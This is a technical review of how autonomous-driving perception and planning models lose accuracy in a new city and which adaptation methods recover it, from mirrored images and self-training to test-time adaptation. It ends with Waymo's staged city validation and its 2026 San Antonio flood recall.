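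3. Copies of the policy control all the cars. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. The policy learns to earn more points. A penalty discourages it from abandoning actions that it considered likely after step 1, which helps it to keep driving like a human.

The points don't depend on which side of the road a car uses. The policy presumably learns the correct side because cars start in their proper lanes, so crossing over puts a car in the path of others.

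After practice, the Boston-trained policy reached its goal in 87 to 94 percent of Singapore scenes, depending on the saved version tested. In the Boston scene that had previously ended in a head-on collision, all four cars kept right and reached their goals. Practising on the target city's map was important, because a policy that practised in Boston and then drove in Singapore improved much less. Practice helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right in both cities, which again suggests that driving side is only part of the problem.

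The practice and test scenes in Singapore used the same roads in one district, One-North. This is realistic for a developer who has mapped the area before launch, but it doesn't show how the policy would do elsewhere in the city. The simulator also supplied exact positions, so the test doesn't measure whether a camera or LiDAR model would estimate them accurately enough.

### Mirrored camera images

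Developers could try to create left-hand training data by mirroring camera images recorded in right-hand traffic. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tested this with PilotNet, a small network that predicts a steering angle directly from camera images. They trained versions of it on original or mirrored American images, fine-tuned two of them on 30,000 frames selected from about five hours of Australian driving, and tested the versions on highways in Queensland, Australia.

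The table shows the mean squared error, its square root in degrees and the correlation between predicted and true steering angles. The last column shows what share of the influence on the prediction came from the parts of the image left of the lane, inside it and right of it.

| Training | Squared error | Square root | Correlation | Left / lane / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 18.5° | −0.18 | 25 / 42 / 33% |
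| Mirrored American images | 930.03 | 30.5° | −0.47 | 75 / 21 / 4% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 2.0° | 0.22 | 41 / 48 / 10% |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 3.51 | 1.9° | 0.44 | 53 / 27 / 19% |

Training on mirrored images alone nearly tripled the squared error. Mirroring helped only when the model was then fine-tuned on real Australian images, and the error was 16 percent lower than with fine-tuning the ordinary American model. With ResNet, a deeper network, it was 7 percent lower. These gains are small, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of them may be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning on real local data.

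Mehraban and colleagues attribute the failure of mirrored images to reversed signs and text and to the changed position of vehicles in their lanes, but other causes seem more important. Errors of 18 to 30 degrees on fairly straight highways are far too large for driving side alone to explain. The cameras and cars also differed between the two countries, and fine-tuning could correct for all of these changes.

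The steering labels may also have been a problem. A left bend becomes a right bend in a mirrored image, so the steering angle has to change sign. The paper describes mirroring the images but doesn't mention reversing the angles. If the angles kept their original sign, the model learned to steer the wrong way, which would help explain the negative correlation.

The model trained only on mirrored images relied most on the left side of the road and steered worst. A model's reliance on the side expected in left-hand traffic therefore doesn't prove that it can drive there.

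### Why a mirrored street isn't a real left-hand street

Mirroring images puts oncoming traffic and the nearer kerb on the correct sides, but it also reverses all text and numbers, including those on stop signs, speed limit signs and lorries. A model trained on many such images could learn to recognise signs that don't exist and become worse at reading real ones.

Mirroring an image makes asymmetric vehicles partly correct for the other side of the road. A mirrored American bus has its doors on the left, like an Australian bus, but its number plate is backwards. Mirroring also can't add vehicle types that are missing from the source country.

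American roads use yellow lines to separate opposing traffic, while British roads generally use white ones. Mirroring an American image leaves the centre line yellow, so a model trained on such images could learn to identify the oncoming side by a colour that won't help in Britain.

Mirroring the source images changes the camera's apparent position if the camera isn't in the middle of the car. Suppose it sits 20 centimetres left of centre in both the source and target cars. The mirrored images look as if they came from a camera 20 centimetres right of centre, so they don't match the target car's view.

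Mirroring a recording can turn legal driving into illegal driving. An American driver's legal right turn on red becomes a left turn on red, which is illegal in Britain. A planner that imitates the mirrored recording would learn to make that turn.

### Why a lane map may avoid the problem

A lane map can give a policy the same inputs whether traffic keeps left or right. Suppose a two-way street has one 3.5-metre lane in each direction. A car in the middle of its lane is 1.75 metres from the right-hand road edge in Boston and 5.25 metres from it in Singapore. A policy that learned to stay 1.75 metres from the right-hand edge would drive into oncoming traffic in Singapore. If the policy instead uses the car's distance from the centre of its lane and the angle between the car's heading and the lane's direction, both are zero in either city when the car is driving correctly.

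In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies from scratch in simulation, using real and artificial road maps but no recordings of human drivers. Each map stores the legal direction of its lanes, and a policy loses points for driving against it. They found that policies can learn to follow lanes this way. A policy trained only on the American cities in nuPlan scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. One trained on all four nuPlan cities, including Singapore, scored 0.748.

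The realism score is a rough measure of how closely the simulated cars' speeds, distances and positions match recorded human driving. In the NOMAD tests, the Boston-trained policy reached its goal in 42 percent of Singapore scenes and the Singapore-trained policy in 55 percent, yet their realism scores differed by only 0.02. Each TerraZero result also covers only about 100 scenes, so a difference of 0.001 is too small to be meaningful.

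A separate safety score gives stronger evidence. It is the lowest of four scores for collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and the time left before a possible collision. Other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so a car on the wrong side would have met oncoming traffic. The five policies in this test averaged 0.833 in Singapore, about the same as in Boston and Pittsburgh. Four of them had trained only on maps where traffic keeps right, and because the fifth could have scored at most 1, those four averaged at least 0.79 in Singapore.

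A lane map alone isn't enough, because UrbanDriver and the unadapted NOMAD policies also had one. Training probably explains the difference. In recordings from Las Vegas or Boston, staying near the right-hand edge and following the lane's direction often lead to the same path, so imitating those recordings does little to teach a policy to follow the lane's direction rather than the edge. The TerraZero policies practised from random starting positions and lost points for going the wrong way, which directly trained them to use the lane's direction.

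This may also explain why practice in Boston alone helped so little in the NOMAD tests. NOMAD deliberately keeps the policy close to how Boston drivers behave, which could also keep it driving on the right. Wu and colleagues credit their own result to randomly varying vehicle handling and rewards during training, but they did not test which part of their method was responsible.

The TerraZero policies receive exact positions and a correct lane map. A car that relies only on cameras must infer each lane's direction from markings, signs and other vehicles, and a model trained in one country may misread these cues in another. The map models trained in Boston could barely locate lane dividers in Singapore. A stored map avoids this problem, as long as the map is up to date and the car knows its exact position.

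A driving policy that has the direction of every lane can still get priority wrong. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested a policy trained against copies of itself on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In 63 scenes, one car approached a junction or roundabout on a main road while another approached from a side road with a stop line. In 59 percent of them, the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have stopped. A developer would need to include priority rules in training and test them separately, even for a city where traffic keeps to the same side as in training.

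## Which methods reduce the loss, and by how much?

Labelling a small amount of data from the new city usually closes more of the gap than any other method. In one test, labels for about 24 minutes of driving in Singapore closed roughly 86 percent of the gap for a model that classifies LiDAR points, while the best method without labels closed about a quarter. Redrawing labelled images in the style of the new city closed 46 percent of the gap for a weak object detector and 23 percent for a map model. A method that adapts the model during the drive removed 10 to 36 percent of a planner's extra path error in Singapore, but a human, not the planner, was driving the car.

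The methods below are ordered by how much they need from the new city, from nothing to labels. Two remedies from earlier sections need little. Correcting car sizes requires only the average size of local cars, and practising in simulation requires a lane map but no recordings.

### Training on more cities

A developer can widen the training data before choosing a new city. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps a planner at roadworks in the United States, using training scenes made from ordinary dashcam videos from 17 cities. A single moving camera gives no reliable scale, so the method matches the videos to street-level photographs with known positions to get each car's path in metres.

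OneVL, a vision-language model that had learned to plan on NAVSIM, was fine-tuned on scenes from different numbers of cities. The error is the average distance between the planned and driven paths over four seconds.

| Cities used for fine-tuning | Path error, metres |
|---|---|
| None | 1.390 |
| Los Angeles only | 0.943 |
| 10 | 0.824 |
| 17 | 0.827 |

Training on Los Angeles alone gave about four fifths of the improvement and reduced the error in 15 of the other 16 cities. Much of this gain probably has little to do with geography, because NAVSIM has few roadworks and no dashcam footage, and scenes from any one city could teach the model about both. The models trained on one city and on 17 hardly differed over the first 1.5 seconds. More cities helped mainly after that, when the planner has to anticipate a lane shift instead of continuing its current movement.

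The plateau after ten cities doesn't establish that ten are enough for a perception model, because all 17 cities are in one country and the test measures planned paths, not detection. Each added city also brought more scenes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

For perception, the best evidence that varied training data helps is the earlier result on foreign traffic signs. A cleaner test would keep the hours of driving constant and change only the number of countries, which is now possible with datasets such as NVIDIA's, recorded in 25 countries. Better pretraining also requires no data from the target domain, and DINOv3's gains in bad weather suggest that pretraining can matter as much as the adaptation method.

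### Letting the model label the new city

If a developer has recorded the new city but not labelled it, the model can supply labels itself. This is called self-training, and its simplest form has three steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled source data.
2. Run it on the target recordings and keep only the labels to which it gives a high probability. These are the pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together.

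Self-training can reinforce a wrong label. For example, a model trained in Boston might label a bush in Singapore as a vehicle with 95 percent probability. The label would pass the filter, and the new model would learn that such bushes are vehicles. It may then mislabel similar bushes, and another round of self-training would spread the error further. A stricter filter removes uncertain labels but not confident mistakes. *Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation* shows a real case, a Singapore bush that the adapted model still labelled as a vehicle. The error disappeared only when training combined some Singapore labels with adaptation on unlabelled data.

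xMUDA, the method in that paper, uses a second sensor as a check. Its camera and LiDAR networks each have an additional output that tries to predict the other network's class probabilities. For each point, the agreement loss is

agreement loss = Σ_c P_c × ln(P_c / Q_c),

where P_c is the probability that one network gives to class c, and Q_c is the other network's prediction of it. Suppose the LiDAR network gives a point a 90 percent probability of being a vehicle and 10 percent of being vegetation. If the camera network predicts 50 percent for each, the loss is 0.37. If it predicts 80 and 20 percent, the loss falls to 0.04. The calculation needs no labels, so the networks can train on it in both cities.

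Without the additional outputs, the networks would have to agree on their main outputs, and they could lower the agreement loss by making the same mistakes. In a test with a strong agreement loss and no additional outputs, the two networks ended up always choosing the same class, and their accuracy collapsed.

The table gives mIoU for the move from Boston to Singapore.

| Training | Camera | LiDAR | Both |
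|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 58.4 | 62.8 | 68.2 |
| Self-training | 62.0 | 64.8 | 70.4 |
| Agreement loss | 64.4 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| Agreement loss, then self-training | 67.0 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| Target-trained | 75.4 | 76.0 | 79.6 |

The full method closed 51 percent of the camera's gap, 20 percent of the LiDAR's and 26 percent of the gap for both sensors together. With both sensors, plain self-training achieved 2.2 of the 3 points gained. This may be because averaging two networks helps most when they make different mistakes, and the agreement loss makes their predictions more alike. The paper gives this explanation for a similar pattern in its tests with a few labels.

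The agreement loss helped more where self-training failed. In the move from the small, computer-generated Virtual KITTI dataset to real images, self-training alone lowered the camera score from 26.8 to 21.5, but adding the agreement loss raised it to 45.8. At night, self-training alone slightly lowered the camera score, while the full method closed about 72 percent of the camera's gap. Darkness barely affects the LiDAR network, so its predictions could guide the camera network's training.

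Adding self-training to the agreement loss lowered the combined night score from 67.4 to 64.4. Without labelled night data, a developer could not directly tell that the agreement loss alone worked better.

### Adapting a map model

Self-training is harder for camera-based map models because their first labels in a new city are so poor. HierDAMap, the method of Li and colleagues, therefore draws on a more reliable source of labels as well:

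1. A teacher copy of the model labels the target images. After each training step, its parameters become 99 percent of their old values plus 1 percent of the current model's, so that no single batch changes the labels much.
2. The current model, the student, sees altered versions of the same images and learns to reproduce the teacher's map.
3. An existing segmentation system, built on the pretrained models Segment Anything and CLIP, labels the camera images from both cities. The student learns to match these labels and to keep them consistent when it projects them onto the map.
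4. The method pastes vehicles from source images into target images and adds their known positions to the map labels. This gives the student some objects in the new city whose distance it can learn from.

Mean IoU for transfer from Boston to Singapore rose from 10.9 to 17.5. The teacher and student alone reached 13.7, and adding the image labels raised it to 15.8. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary self-training and from a segmentation system that already worked in both cities. The steps aimed at distance and position added less.

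Drivable area improved from 40.2 to 51.6 IoU and walkways from 7.0 to 15.6, but stop lines reached only 7.3. In the other direction, the mean rose from 11.9 to 16.6. Without a reference model, the share of the gap that adaptation closed is unknown. In Singapore, the adapted model still scored only about half as high as the unadapted model did in the rain test.

In the test with a finer grid, the approach barely improved detection of pedestrian crossings. Their score rose only from 0.00 to 0.01 in Boston and from 1.4 to 1.5 in Singapore, while the score for lane dividers in Boston rose from 7.1 to 11.2. If a model finds almost no crossings, its pseudo-labels contain almost none to learn from.

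### Redrawing the source city

*CityGen* avoids pseudo-labels by generating images for labels that already exist. It starts with a labelled scene from Singapore and produces new camera images that look like Boston:

1. The system projects the scene's lane lines and 3D object boxes into each camera view, which gives a drawing of where everything should be.
2. A vision-language model describes unlabelled videos from Boston, including their buildings, plants and light.
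3. An image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The drawing guides every stage, while one of the Boston descriptions sets the style.
4. The perception model trains on the generated images with the original Singapore labels, then on the real Singapore images.

Object detection in Boston rose from 10.18 to 13.06 mAP, closing 46 percent of the gap to the reference score of 16.45. The map score rose from 43.47 to 50.84 mIoU, closing 23 percent of the gap to 76.01. Path error fell from 1.045 to 0.984 metres, closing about 35 percent of the gap to 0.871. These percentages are rough because of the two-city reference model and the weak detector.

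To check whether the Boston style matters, the researchers repeated the test with descriptions of Singapore, and again without any descriptions.

| Generated images | Detection, mAP | Map, mIoU | Path error, metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.18 | 43.47 | 1.045 |
| No descriptions | 10.32 | 45.29 | 1.130 |
| Singapore descriptions | 11.24 | 46.12 | 1.169 |
| Boston descriptions | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.984 |

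With descriptions of the wrong city, detection and mapping kept only a little over a third of their gains. The rest came from matching the style to Boston. Planning did worse with images in the wrong style than with no generated images.

Generated images don't always help. Of the five rival generators compared, two slightly lowered the detection score, and two lowered the map score by about 4 and 5 points. The best rival, Epona, reached 12.29 mAP in detection and 46.85 mIoU in mapping.

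The method changes a city's appearance but not its roads. A redrawn Singapore street may have Boston's brick buildings, but it keeps Singapore's junctions, lane widths and left-hand traffic. This could explain why the map model recovered a smaller share of its loss than the detector did. A developer could try taking the road layouts from a map of the target city instead, but would then have to invent the traffic.

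The approach can also reduce the labelling needed in the source city. With a fifth of the real Singapore data, the models scored 11.18 mAP in detection and 47.88 mIoU in mapping, better than the source-only models trained on all of it, but path error rose to 1.147 metres.

### Driving the same streets beforehand

Unlabelled recordings are more useful if they show the streets the car will later drive on. PreSight, the method of Yuan and colleagues mentioned earlier, supplements the model's live camera images with a stored 3D description built from such recordings. It builds this description by removing vehicles and pedestrians from the recordings and attaching image features from DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3.

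Yuan and colleagues trained map models in Boston and in the Queenstown district of Singapore, and tested them in the two other Singapore districts. The stored descriptions came from a third of the scenes in those two districts, about 27 minutes of unlabelled video. StreamMapNet's score rose from 11.1 to 25.7 mAP and MapTR's from 7.7 to 23.1. These are large improvements for so little video, although the test districts were in a city where the models had already trained.

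The gain depends on how many earlier drives are available. StreamMapNet reached 21.6 mAP with half of them and fell back to 12.0 with none. A version that used the stored descriptions without live images still scored 19.8, so most of the accuracy came from the earlier drives. Such a model may do well on streets the fleet has recorded and poorly just outside them. It also requires the vehicle's position, though random position errors with a standard deviation of half a metre reduced the score only to 24.5.

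The stored descriptions help only with things that stay in place. In a related test, they raised the mIoU for static classes, such as pavements and vegetation, from 38.2 to 50.5, but the score for movable objects stayed at 24.4. A developer would need another method for unfamiliar vehicles.

Building the descriptions took roughly 20 hours on one graphics processor per square kilometre, which is a modest amount of extra work for a company that has to drive every street before launch anyway.

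### Adapting during the drive

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, so it needs no recordings in advance. The method that Fang and colleagues tested on SparseDrive changes only 7,680 of the model's 86 million parameters, all of them in layers that rescale values inside the network. It repeats four steps as new images arrive:

1. It measures how uncertain the object detector is. For an output with probability q, the uncertainty is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is highest at 50 percent.
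2. It compares the car's actual position with the position that an earlier plan had predicted for this moment.
3. It adjusts the parameters to reduce both the uncertainty and the position error, but keeps each parameter within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values.
4. It keeps the adjustment only if the new parameters would have predicted the car's current position better than the old ones.

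In the test, the method discarded all changes at the end of each 20-second scene. The model had trained only in Boston, where its average path error was 0.61 metres.

| Singapore district | Error before, metres | Error after, metres | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 21.3% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 9.9% |

The percentages are shares of the difference from the Boston error, not of the domain gap, which would require a model trained in Singapore to measure. The method recovered the least in the district with the largest error.

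A more serious problem is that the test gave the method information a robotaxi wouldn't have. A human drove the car in nuScenes, so when the method compared an earlier plan with the car's actual position, it was comparing the plan with what a driver in Singapore had just done. A robotaxi follows its own plan. If it mistakenly plans to drift right and then does so, the plan and the movement agree, and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

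The method would then have to rely mainly on the detector's uncertainty, which seems to help planning much less. When the planner UniAD was tested on noisy images, reducing uncertainty alone removed 1.4 percent of the extra path error, while the full method removed 29.5 percent. Using only the position comparison removed 20.2 percent but slightly increased collisions. A car with a human driver could still supply the full signal, so a developer might use the method while collecting data before launch.

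Fang and colleagues ran a small test in which the planners controlled a simulated car on ten Bench2Drive routes with noisy images. The driving score improved for all five models, but often only slightly. SparseDriveV2 rose from 40.6 to 45.3, compared with 82.6 on clean images, and still collided on eight of the ten routes. The test did not include a new city. Where they had several configurations, Fang and colleagues reported the one with the highest adapted score, which favours the method.

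### A model that changes after approval

Adapting a model during the drive makes it harder to show that the car is safe. Before launch, a developer tests one fixed set of parameters. If the parameters then change with every image, nobody has tested the version on the road, and two cars with the same software can end up with different parameters after taking different routes.

The method's safeguards reduce this problem but don't remove it. The limit of 0.005 applies to the distance from a running average, not from the approved model, and that average can itself move. The check before each adjustment measures only how well the model would have predicted the car's position, not whether it still detects pedestrians. A change could pass because it improves the predicted path on an empty road, yet make the detector miss a pedestrian at the next junction.

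Adaptation can also let errors build up. In one test with noisy images and the safeguards switched off, SparseDrive's path error between the 21st and 25th frames was higher with adaptation than without it. With the safeguards on, adaptation again reduced the error, but it still rose in some scenes.

A developer could avoid most of these difficulties by adapting the model offline, freezing it and testing it before release. The frozen model couldn't adapt to sudden fog, but a city's buildings, road markings and vehicles don't change from one minute to the next. If a car must adapt while driving, its developer could at least set a fixed limit on how far the parameters can move from their approved values, test versions near that limit and record every change so that investigators can reconstruct the model after a crash.

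### Labelling a little of the new city

*Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation*, by the xMUDA researchers, also tested training with a limited number of labels. It used labels for 2,884 frames of the Singapore training data, about 24 minutes of driving at two frames per second, and treated the other 6,781 as unlabelled. Half of each training batch came from Boston and half from the labelled Singapore frames.

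| Training data | Camera | LiDAR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston labels | 58.8 | 63.2 | 68.5 |
| Boston labels, unlabelled Singapore | 66.2 | 65.1 | 70.1 |
| Some Singapore labels only | 70.5 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Boston and some Singapore labels | 72.3 | 73.1 | 78.1 |
| The same, plus unlabelled Singapore | 75.5 | 74.8 | 78.8 |

With both sensors, the smaller set of Singapore labels added 9.6 points, while adaptation without Singapore labels added 1.6. The model trained on all the Singapore labels scored 79.6, so the smaller set closed roughly 86 percent of the gap. This share is approximate because the two experiments used different training splits, and the paper warns against comparing them.

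Keeping the Boston data raised the combined score from 74.2 to 78.1. The unlabelled Singapore frames then added only 0.7 points with both sensors, but 3.1 with the camera alone. For a car that relies on cameras, labelling some of the data and using self-training on the rest would therefore make sense.

When the source data is large and the new place is fairly similar, plenty of unlabelled driving data from the new place can help more than a small labelled set. In the paper's test in rainy Kirkland, the combined score was 64.4 without adaptation. Adding 11,853 labelled Kirkland frames raised it to 69.3, adapting to 94,624 unlabelled frames instead raised it to 71.9, and using both raised it to 73.1. Training only on the Kirkland labels gave 60.3, worse than not adapting at all.

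The earlier LiDAR results with ten labelled scenes and with a tenth of the bus data also support labelling a small amount of data. The best frames to label are probably those that show local vehicles, signs and road layouts, because a random sample would mostly contain cars and roads that the model already recognises.

### How the gains compare

The table gives the main result for each method. The remaining gap is the distance to the reference model, where one exists.

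| Method | Needed from the new city | Measured gain | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training cities instead of one | Nothing | Path error from 0.943 to 0.824 m at US roadworks | Not measured |
| Test-time adaptation | Live sensor data and the car's movement | Path error lower by 0.07 to 0.16 m | Not measured; 0.29 to 0.64 m above the Boston error |
| Self-training | Unlabelled recordings | 68.2 to 70.4 mIoU for LiDAR points | 9.2 points |
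| xMUDA with self-training | Unlabelled camera and LiDAR recordings | 68.2 to 71.2 mIoU for LiDAR points | 8.4 points |
| HierDAMap | Unlabelled camera recordings | 10.9 to 17.5 mIoU for maps | Not measured |
| CityGen, detection | Unlabelled videos | 10.18 to 13.06 mAP | 3.4 points |
| CityGen, maps | Unlabelled videos | 43.5 to 50.8 mIoU | 25.2 points |
| PreSight | Earlier drives on the same streets | 11.1 to 25.7 mAP for maps | Not measured |
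| A few labels | 2,884 labelled frames | 68.5 to 78.1 mIoU for LiDAR points | About 1.5 points |
| A few labels with adaptation | The same labels and 6,781 unlabelled frames | 68.5 to 78.8 mIoU for LiDAR points | About 0.8 points |

Only the rows for LiDAR points are similar enough to compare directly. The other rows cover different tasks, models and test scenes, so a gain of 15 points for one method and 3 for another doesn't mean the first is five times as good.

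Some of these gains would be smaller in practice, because researchers often use target labels to choose settings. xMUDA used 2,770 labelled Singapore frames for this purpose, almost as many as the 2,884 labelled frames that closed most of the gap when the model trained on them. A developer with those labels should train on most of them, and one with none might choose a worse version of the model than the researchers did.

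A developer can reduce this bias by choosing all settings on one pair of cities and applying them unchanged to another. For a launch in Singapore, the developer could tune the method on a move from Boston to Pittsburgh and use a small labelled set from Singapore only for the final test.

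## How do robotaxi operators validate a new city, and what has slipped through?

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service, introduces its cars to a new city in stages, from manual driving to public rides without a driver. Its descriptions of these stages don't include the scores required to advance. The failures behind its recalls in 2025 and 2026 involved temporary conditions on ordinary roads, such as a flood, a stopped school bus or a closed lane. Most were not specific to one city. In San Antonio, a car detected floodwater but drove into it. Waymo traced its first school-bus violations in this period to a software update for the whole fleet.

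### From manual driving to public rides

On test trips to new cities, Waymo first has human specialists drive a small fleet by hand, according to its 2023 blog post. The software then drives while a specialist sits at the wheel and reports anything unusual, and engineers test the software in a virtual replica of the city. For London, Waymo also lists closed-course tests. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026), which announced a service in Munich, adds an initial step of mapping the streets in detail.

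In the final stages of validation, operators run cars with nobody at the wheel before opening the service to the public. Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, reported on 8 July that Waymo would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Waymo opened to the public in San Diego, Tampa and Denver on 1 September, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, so driverless testing there lasted less than eight weeks.

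The table shows what each stage can reveal and which pass criteria are missing from Waymo's accounts.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Missing criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving and mapping | Local signs, vehicles and road layouts | Whether the software would drive safely | Number of miles and streets |
| Closed course | Responses to dangers that testers set up | Dangers that nobody thought of | List of tests and required pass rate |
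| Simulation | Behaviour in many versions of a scene | Differences between simulated and real sensor data | Allowed failure rate |
| Specialist at the wheel | Errors in real traffic | What would have happened without a takeover | Allowed rate of takeovers |
| Driverless tests | Whether the car and remote staff cope alone | Rare events | Duration and allowed incidents |
| Public rides | Problems at pick-ups and in heavy use | Errors that cause no crash or complaint | Conditions for a pause |

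The manual stage also provides training data. The Singapore results in the previous section suggest that Waymo could close most of a model's domain gap by labeling even a small part of that data.

Simulation can reintroduce geographic leakage, since Waymo describes using virtual cities both to train its system and to test it. Leakage matters less for a robotaxi than for a benchmark, because the car will drive on the same streets in service. But it could hide a weakness at roadworks, where the street no longer matches the layout the system learned.

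Takeovers are hard to interpret because the specialist steps in before anyone can see how the software would have handled the situation. Engineers can continue the scene in simulation, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers react. A takeover rate may also be low because the specialists waited longer before stepping in or because the streets were quiet.

Waymo sometimes changes the vehicle along with the city. Popa reports that Denver, San Diego and Las Vegas were the first cities where most of the fleet was the Ojai, a four-passenger van with Waymo's sixth-generation system. A new sensor layout can lower accuracy by itself. If the vans made more errors in Denver than the older cars do in Phoenix, Waymo would need to run both vehicles in one city to find out why.

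### London

Waymo has been testing in London since autumn 2025, according to Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*. Local professionals drove tens of thousands of miles manually, and in 2026 the software began driving with specialists at the wheel. Waymo says its approach ensures the system "safely generalises to new environments", but gives no London test results to support this.

Tens of thousands of miles are enough to record many streets, signs and vehicles, but not many rare events. Waymo's American fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it covers that distance in roughly one to four hours.

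British zebra crossings show why recording a city is only part of validating a robotaxi there. The crossing is marked by black and white stripes, with a Belisha beacon, a flashing amber globe on a striped pole, at each end. Drivers must give way to anyone on the crossing. In the United States, a flashing amber light generally means only that drivers should proceed with caution, so a car could detect the beacon correctly and still approach too fast if its planner applies the American rule. Beacons also flash whether or not anyone is there, so the car has to detect pedestrians and predict whether they will step out. A developer could test this on a closed course with a dummy that moves out late from behind a parked van.

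Emergency vehicles cause a similar problem. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told Koopman that sirens vary between cities and that solid and flashing lights can have different meanings. Waymo trains its cars to recognise police officers and hand gestures. In unusual cases, a car can ask a remote operator for help, for instance when it needs to know whether someone has the authority to direct it through a red light. Waymo also trains with local police and emergency services months before a launch.

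Left-hand traffic may be one of the easier changes for Waymo if its planner follows mapped lane directions, as the TerraZero policies did. The remaining risk is greatest where the map is out of date, for example when roadworks move traffic to the other side of the road.

Test drives also differ from ordinary trips. Residents of Shoreditch complained that Waymo's cars repeatedly reversed down a narrow street at night. Panigrahi said the cars were collecting data, few passengers would travel there, and Waymo now had enough data to avoid the street. Passengers will send many cars to stations and crowded pubs, where stopping safely is harder. Panigrahi says the public service will start with a few cars in a smaller area, which would limit how many people are exposed to any problem that testing missed.

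In its inquiry into driverless services, the London Assembly Transport Committee heard about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and poor interactions with emergency services (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, October 2026). The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who was San Francisco's director of transportation when robotaxis arrived there, also questioned the operators' safety claims. This evidence is witness testimony rather than measured error rates, but it covers problems that a crash rate can easily miss.

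No company had permission to sell driverless rides in London by mid-September 2026. Popa lists three requirements:

1. The Vehicle Certification Agency must list the car as safe for self-driving in London's conditions.
2. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency must issue a passenger permit.
3. Transport for London (TfL) must consent.

None of these steps was complete by late August. Waymo had planned a passenger pilot in April and a commercial service in September. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blames technical problems and disputes within TfL and City Hall. In October, the committee noted that TfL had still not given a date for publishing its guidance on consent. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how well Waymo's cars drive in London.

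### Munich, Tokyo and Toronto

In late August 2026, Waymo announced that manual driving in Munich would begin within weeks and that it aimed to open to the public towards the end of 2027. That leaves about 15 months between the first manual drives and public service. Traffic in Munich keeps to the right, as in American cities, but the signs, vehicles and priority rules are different.

Waymo began manual driving in Tokyo in 2025 with drivers from a local taxi company. Traffic keeps left there, as it does in London, so experience with lane positions and turns could help in both cities, but perception models have to learn Japanese signs and road markings separately.

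Snow is an added challenge in Toronto. Waymo says it is building its sixth-generation system for a wide range of weather, but its Toronto page gives no opening date. Denver also gets heavy snow and will provide evidence sooner, because the winter of 2026 is its first with public service. But if Waymo suspends service whenever it snows, a winter without crashes will show little about how well its cars drive in snow.

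### Operators that take other routes

The British company Wayve uses an end-to-end driving model that doesn't depend on detailed maps. This removes the mapping stage and avoids errors from outdated maps, but the model has to infer each lane's direction and any closures from sensor data. Wayve developed its system in London, where traffic keeps left, so the unfamiliar case is a city where traffic keeps right.

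Wayve and Uber launched a public service in London on 3 September 2026 with an operator ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars must have a human driver because they are private hire vehicles (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Waymo, by contrast, removed the human before opening to the public in its newest American cities.

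Wayve's approach gives it early experience with real passengers and destinations. But its 15 licensed cars can't collect much data quickly. At 100 miles a day each, they would cover 10,500 miles a week. The launch is also weak evidence of readiness for driverless service, because the driver may be the only reason a supervised trip goes well.

According to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into the Dallas operation of Avride, another Uber partner, in May 2026. The investigation followed 16 crashes in four months and concerned "excessive assertiveness and insufficient capability". This points to a general weakness, but only results from the same software in another city could show how much Dallas contributed.

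The Next Web also reports that a system malfunction in April 2026 left more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stuck in traffic in Wuhan. Baidu had run driverless cars in Wuhan for several years, so unfamiliar streets probably weren't the cause. Testing a small fleet in a new city may not reveal a fault that stops many cars at once.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be impassable but continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

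Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. According to the recall report, the vehicles slow but do not stop when they detect hazardous water on higher-speed roads. Better detection alone would not have prevented the incident, because the car had already detected the water and responded wrongly.

Perception may still have contributed. Cameras and LiDAR mainly detect the surface of murky water, so a shallow puddle and a flooded dip can look alike. The planner has to trade off the danger of driving on against the danger of stopping on a fast road. At 40 mph, a car braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 53 metres to stop, and the traffic behind has to stop too. This trade-off could explain why the defect affected only faster roads, but the recall report does not give a cause.

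A simulation or closed-course test of deep water on a fast road might have revealed the fault before launch. Waymo may also have had a warning on 4 April, when another of its empty cars had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio, according to Traffic Technology Today, although the cause may have been different.

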